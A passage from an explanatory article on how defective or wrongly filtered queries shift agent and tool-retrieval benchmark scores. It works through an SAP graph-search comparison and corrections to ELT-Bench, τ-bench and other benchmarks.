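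## How filtering and leftover defects change benchmark scores

No set of checks removes every defective query, and most checks remove some sound ones too. A few mistakes make little difference when one system scores 90% and another 50%, but they can change which of two close systems scores higher. The SAP team's main result, a lead of only 2.6 percentage points, is a good case for working out how much a few queries matter.

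### How few queries could reverse the SAP result

Bansal and colleagues compare their graph-based search method with a hybrid baseline, which combines a search by meaning with a search by keyword. Their percentages imply the class sizes in this table. The other columns give the graph method's lead over the baseline, counted in queries, when each method returns three, five or ten tools:

| Class | Queries | Lead at 3 | Lead at 5 | Lead at 10 |
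|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional multi-step | 80 | 0 | −3 | +5 |
| Explicit multi-step | 111 | +7 | −5 | +3 |
| Implicit multi-step | 74 | +4 | −3 | +3 |
| Information retrieval + multi-intent | 78 | +8 | 0 | −3 |
| Multi-intent | 85 | +18 | +7 | 0 |
| Single-intent (real queries) | 75 | +4 | +5 | +5 |
| All | 503 | +41 | +1 | +13 |

At ten tools, the graph method finds every needed tool for 462 queries and the baseline does so for 449. Five of the 13 extra queries are real and eight are from the 428 generated ones. At five tools, the totals are 398 and 397, but the graph method is four behind on the generated queries.

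Fixing a defective query can reduce the lead by one or two. If only the graph method passed the query and the team drops it, the lead falls by one. If the team corrects the reference sequence instead, and only the baseline passes the corrected version, the lead falls by two. These are the smallest numbers of changes that would put the baseline ahead:

| Tools returned | Graph method | Baseline | Queries to drop | References to correct |
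|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 355 | 314 | 42 | 21 |
| 5 | 398 | 397 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 462 | 449 | 14 | 7 |

Fourteen queries are 3.3% of the generated set, and seven are 1.6%. Most of the audits described earlier found higher defect rates than that.

This is a worst case, though, because all those defects would have to favour the graph method. Defects unrelated to the choice of method hardly change the lead. If a random 10% of the generated queries were defective and the team dropped them, the expected lead at ten tools would fall only from 13 to about 12.

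The lead could also be partly luck, even if every query is sound. How likely that is depends on how many queries only one of the two methods passed. Bansal and colleagues don't report this number, but their totals at ten tools put it between 19 and 95. If it is above about 40, a lead of 13 queries would not be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, the usual test for comparing two systems on the same questions.

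### Which defects would favour one method

Many of the defects that earlier checks are meant to catch can't affect this comparison much. CompleteRecall doesn't depend on parameters or tool order, and a wrong class label changes only the per-class scores. If the reference sequence contains a completely unrelated tool, both methods will probably fail the query, which lowers both scores without changing the lead.

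An unnecessary tool is more of a problem when it is closely related to the right one. Suppose the request to change the amount of expense R1234 needs only the updating tool, but the reference sequence also contains a tool that reads expenses. An ordinary search may rank the reading tool low because the request doesn't mention reading. The graph method is more likely to find it, because both tools deal with expenses and take a report ID, and it would then get credit for finding an unnecessary tool. This defect is fairly likely in the SAP set, since a query may not need every tool on its path.

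Other defects would help the baseline. If the generator copied words from a tool's description, a keyword search would find the tool easily. The SAP prompt prevents this by forbidding exact words or phrases from the descriptions, but that rule may be too strict. Real employees probably use some of the same words as the documentation, and if so, the rule makes keyword search score lower than it would in practice.

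### When the queries and the winning method share a design

Checking queries one at a time can't show whether the whole set suits one method. For example, the SAP team built the generated queries from graphs of tools, and the winning method also searches a graph of tools.

The team generated queries from a graph that links tools by their inputs and guessed outputs. The search method uses a different graph, whose links are facts that GPT-4o extracts from the tools' documentation, such as which parameters a tool has and which business objects it deals with. The method finds the places in this graph that match the query, adds everything one link away, and has a re-ranking model choose the ten best tools. Both graphs come from descriptions of the same tools, and both connect tools that share parameters. Tools that appear together in a generated query are therefore probably closer together in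 the search graph than tools that appear together in a real request.

The graph method has its largest lead on the multi-intent queries, finding all the tools for 77 of 85 queries when it returns three tools, compared with 59 for the baseline. This is somewhat concerning because these queries are supposed to contain independent requests, so links between tools should help less than in the other classes with several tools. One possible explanation is that the requests aren't independent, because the generator wrote them from a path of linked tools.

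There is also evidence against a strong bias. The graph method leads by four or five points on the real queries, which were not built from a graph, and trails on the generated ones at five tools. Its lead may also come from considering more candidates, since the baseline passes at most 20 tools to the re-ranking model, while the graph method can pass on every tool next to a matching point in the graph.

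The real queries can't settle this because they are all single-intent. A better test would use real requests that need several tools. Bansal and colleagues presumably have some in their logs, since they generated the other classes to match the distribution of real requests. Even 50 of these would show whether the lead holds for requests that didn't come from a graph. If the logs can't be used, people who haven't seen either graph could write requests from their own work.

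### What correcting a benchmark did to its scores

Researchers can measure the effect of defects directly by correcting a benchmark and rerunning the same systems. Two well-documented examples come from benchmarks with human-written tasks, so they show how defects can change scores but not how common defects are in generated queries.

*ELT-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents can build data pipelines. In each of 100 tasks, an agent copies data from several sources into a warehouse, then transforms it into specified tables (203 across all tasks). People wrote the specifications and the reference answers, and checked them by running each pipeline.

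Many errors still got through. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examined 660 columns in which the output of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not match the reference. Claude Opus 4.5 analysed each mismatch, and a data engineer reviewed every analysis. They attributed 33% of the mismatches to the benchmark. In one case, the agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441, while the reference was 4.41, meaning 4.41%. In another, the "most influential user" of a website meant anyone with a reputation score of exactly 995, although other users had scores above 87,000.

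A table passes only if all its columns match, so one unfair column is enough to fail it. Zanoli and colleagues made the grading program accept equivalent formats and removed 30 columns whose reference values nobody could justify. They then regraded two agents, both built on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Tables passed, of 203 | SWE-Agent | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 46 (22.7%) | 41 (20.2%) |
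| Corrected benchmark | 66 (32.5%) | 66 (32.5%) |

The agents' scores became equal at 66 tables each, although they didn't pass exactly the same ones. Most of the improvement came from changing the grading program. With only that change, SWE-Agent passed 61 tables, and with only the columns removed, it passed 50. Checking the text of the tasks would not have found the formatting problem.

Zanoli and colleagues also report that 67 of the 81 failed tasks they audited (82.7%) contained at least one benchmark error. The agent made mistakes too in 55 of those 67 tasks, so only 12 failed purely because of the benchmark.

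They deliberately kept 32 columns with ambiguous descriptions, reasoning that agents should be able to handle ambiguity. This is questionable when the reference allows only one reading. For example, one column counts a football team's wins in "the 2010 season", which could mean the season that started or the one that ended in 2010. An agent that picks the wrong season fails, even though the description doesn't indicate which one is meant.

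Other audits have found effects of different sizes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of the audited failures on five benchmarks were wrong (confidence interval 10% to 22%). Grader errors were again more common (10.7% of audited failures) than broken tasks (4.7%). *D3-Gym* (2026) reports that correcting 12 tasks in a scientific programming benchmark typically changed the number of tasks a model solved by only one or two.

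### A correction that changed the ranking

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and shop task in τ-bench by hand and released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. People had written these tasks too. According to Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a language model only helped to fill the databases. These are the scores before and after the correction, averaged over three runs:

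| Model | Airline before | Airline after | Shop before | Shop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

Correcting the airline tasks moved GPT-5 from last place to first among the three models. The original order was not very reliable, since the models were within six points of each other on only 50 tasks. But on the corrected tasks, GPT-5 scored about 20 points higher than Qwen3-Thinking, a gap that the original tasks had hidden.

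Some of the original references broke the airline's rules. In one task, the agent was supposed to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation. A model that followed the policy failed the task. Errors like this may be part of the reason GPT-5 did so badly, since they penalize a model for following instructions carefully.

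Fairer marking may not explain the whole gain. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors had limited airline scores to about 70%, which would account for a gain of at most about 30 points, but GPT-5 gained almost 34. They had also added detail to the users' instructions, which can make tasks easier as well as fairer, because 31 of the 50 were underspecified. In some shop tasks, for example, the user asks to pay with "the credit card" when there are two on file.

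The shop scores changed much less, perhaps because Yao, Shinn and colleagues had checked those tasks more thoroughly. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the ones with low success rates. They don't describe doing the same for the airline tasks, which also have more complicated rules.

Correcting the tasks changed conclusions about methods as well as models. *SABER* is mainly about a safeguard that asks for the user's confirmation before an agent changes anything. With GPT-5 on the airline tasks, the safeguard added 17 points on the original benchmark but only 3 on the corrected one. With Qwen3-Thinking, the gain rose from 14 points to 20. The GPT-5 figures in the paper's table contradict Cuadron and colleagues' statement that gains are consistently larger on the corrected version.

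A team can also exclude bad tasks instead of repairing them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks, mostly before they knew of the earlier corrections. When they excluded those 25 tasks, the average rate at which 13 agents succeeded in all five attempts at a task rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

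These averages imply a success rate of only 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Impossible tasks would produce a rate this low, but so would excluding the hardest tasks. Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, so the selection could have inflated the scores. But they checked each task by hand, and Cuadron and colleagues independently found many of the same errors, so most of the exclusions are probably right.

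According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the benchmark's maintainers released corrected tasks of their own in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated.

Benchmarks that depend heavily on human annotation can also contain many errors, so the defects described above don't suggest that generated queries are worse than human ones. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 52.8% and 62.8% of the items examined from two popular database benchmarks of this kind.

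### Corrections that lower scores

Most of these corrections raised scores, partly because the researchers started by examining failed answers. Zanoli and colleagues audited only columns that SWE-Agent had got wrong, then made the grader more lenient and removed columns. None of these changes could turn a pass into a failure. The audit would have missed any wrong reference that the agent had matched by making the same mistake.

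*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, changed how empty and malformed outputs are scored. The original scoring could count them as successes, a weakness that Zhu and colleagues had linked to tasks with an empty reference answer. When *J-tau* counted them as failures, the scores of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B dropped substantially. *J-tau* also repaired invalid tasks, which raised strong models' scores on those tasks.

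Defects can narrow the score gap between strong and weak models, because impossible tasks lower strong models' scores and tasks that reward doing nothing raise weak models' scores.

### How removing sound queries can change the winner

A filter can change the ranking even if it removes every defect. In an invented example, a generator produces 100 simple and 100 complex queries, none defective. The checker wrongly rejects 10% of the simple queries and 40% of the complex ones.

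| | Simple queries passed | Complex queries passed | Score on all 200 | Score on the 150 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 77% |
| System B | 80% | 70% | 75% | 76% |

System B scores higher than System A on the planned mix of queries but lower on the filtered set. The accepted queries contain no defects, so the benchmark would get a perfect audit result.

The difference in rejection rates is exaggerated, but the direction is realistic. A checker has more possible reasons to reject a longer query, and in *GroundAct* people also accepted fewer of the complex tasks than of the simple ones. Some of those complex tasks were defective, so a high rejection rate for one class doesn't by itself show that the checker is unfair to it.

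If the team knows the planned mix of query classes, it can calculate a score for each class and weight the scores by that mix. In the example, this restores the original scores of 72.5% and 75%, but only because the rejected complex queries were no harder than the accepted ones. If the checker also removed the hardest queries within each class, weighting couldn't correct for their absence.

### Valid questions that are too easy

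Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared generated reading tests with tests that people wrote. They had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of CondaQA, which tests whether a model understands what a negation implies, and DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage. For each passage, the pipeline wrote eight questions and kept the first that passed a series of filters.

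After much work on the prompts, about 73% of the final CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions were valid. The researchers also generated edits, which are small changes to a passage or question that test whether a model notices the difference. Other language researchers compared these with human edits and generally thought the generated ones followed the guidelines better.

Models scored higher on the generated edits than on the human ones. The models also ranked differently on the two sets, especially when a model had to answer every version of a question correctly to get credit. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits followed the guidelines better because they were simpler. If so, a checker that tests only whether items follow the guidelines will favor easy ones.

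The comparison covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how much of the lost difficulty came from the filters and how much from the generator. The generator is also old. But the result is a good reason not to treat a high validity rate as proof that a generated test can replace a human one.

### A generated test that kept the ranking

Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result for *YourBench*, a system that generates questions from documents a user supplies. They tested it by recreating seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, using a few Wikipedia pages for each subject. Eight models ranked in exactly the same order on the generated questions as on the originals (a Spearman correlation of 1.00), but scored lower on the generated ones.

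The lower scores could come partly from defective questions rather than harder ones. In a separate set of 2,000 questions from the same system, people judged about 85% valid. If the generated MMLU questions had the same rate, a model that answers 80% of the valid questions correctly and guesses among four options on the invalid ones would score about 72%.

The preserved ranking shows that defects and changes in difficulty don't always affect which model scores highest. It is less reassuring for close comparisons, because eight models can fairly easily stay in the same order if they differ a lot in ability. The two SAP methods are less than three points apart at ten tools. One of those methods also shares a graph with the SAP queries, while the models that answer exam questions share nothing equivalent with those questions.

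*YourBench* also gives a reason to consider diversity as well as validity when choosing a generator. o3-mini had one of the highest validity rates of the generators tested (96%), but its questions were less diverse and often routine. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the most varied questions, with somewhat lower validity.

### Adding difficulty after validation

Keren and colleagues first produce clear, simple tasks and check them, then make them harder, rather than relying on hard tasks to survive the filters. A language model looks for ways to confuse the agent at each step that changes the database. It then adds misleading records, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats, and rewrites the user's instructions so that the user is vaguer, less cooperative or mistaken about something. The reference sequence stays the same, and every harder version has to pass the verifier agent again.

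Success rates were 36% to 55% lower than on the simple versions when Gemini-3-Pro did the rewriting, and 16% to 37% lower when GPT-5.2 did it. Agents also did 30% worse on the half of the tasks with longer sequences, so a team can make a benchmark harder by choosing longer sequences, without making the user's requests less clear.

Keren and colleagues compared the finished tasks with τ-Bench Verified, using six models as agents and two as simulated users. Scores fell in 31 of 33 comparisons. Some of the airline results are surprising:

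| Agent | Simulated user | τ-Bench Verified | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | 57% | 49% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 | 82% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 58% | 34% |

On τ-Bench Verified, Gemini-3-Flash beats GPT-5.2 with either model as the simulated user. On the harder tasks, each agent wins when the other model plays the user, so the ranking depends on the choice of simulated user. Perhaps vague instructions leave more room for the simulated user to help or mislead the agent. A team that adds difficulty this way should test with more than one simulated user before drawing conclusions about the agents.

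Adding difficulty can also reintroduce defects that earlier checks removed. A user who gives a wrong flight number is realistic, and the task is fair if the agent can find the right number in the database or by asking the user. If it can't, the request is inconsistent. A harder task can still have this defect after passing the verifier agent a second time, because the verifier gets hints.

### Scores with and without doubtful queries

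A team rarely knows exactly which of its accepted queries are defective, but it usually knows which are doubtful, such as those that one of two raters rejected, that two checkers disagreed about, or that seemed suspect from models' answers. When comparing two systems, the team can report each system's score on all accepted queries and again without the doubtful ones. If the same system wins both times, leftover defects are less likely to explain the result. If the winner changes, the benchmark can't show which system is better.

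Princeton University publishes τ-bench airline results for all 50 tasks and for a clean set of 26. Its *Benchmark* page for the clean set ranks 13 agents and lists the reasons for excluding the other tasks, such as wrong answer keys and requests for dates already in the past. Accuracy ranges from 21% to 59% on the full set and from 32% to 83% on the clean one, so the agents are further apart without the doubtful tasks. A drawback of the smaller set is that each task counts for almost four percentage points.

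As with any decision to drop queries, the team should choose the doubtful ones before it sees which queries its own system failed.

A simple version of the same test, leaving out one class of queries at a time, can be run on the SAP figures. At ten tools, the graph method stays at least eight queries ahead whichever class is left out. At five tools, it falls six behind without the multi-intent queries and four behind without the real ones. The graph method's lead at ten tools therefore doesn't depend on any one class, but the five-tool result is best described as a tie.

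An audit can put a limit on the worst case. The lead of 13 would remain after any six corrections, since each can change it by at most two. To show with 95% confidence that no more than six of the 428 generated queries are defective, raters would have to read about 150 of them and find no defects. That standard would be demanding for most benchmarks, but it requires about as much reading as a normal audit.

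Benchmark reports should give the yield for each class of query next to the scores, along with the number of queries planned, generated and accepted. If a checker accepted 90% of the simple queries and 60% of the complex ones, readers would know to look at the scores by class before trusting the average, and would want someone to read a sample of the rejected complex queries.

Publishing every system's result on every query would help most. Readers could then drop the queries they doubt, weight the classes differently, and count the queries that only one of two systems passed. Companies like SAP may not be able to release the queries themselves, but a table with each query's number, class, and pass or fail results reveals very little about their tools.
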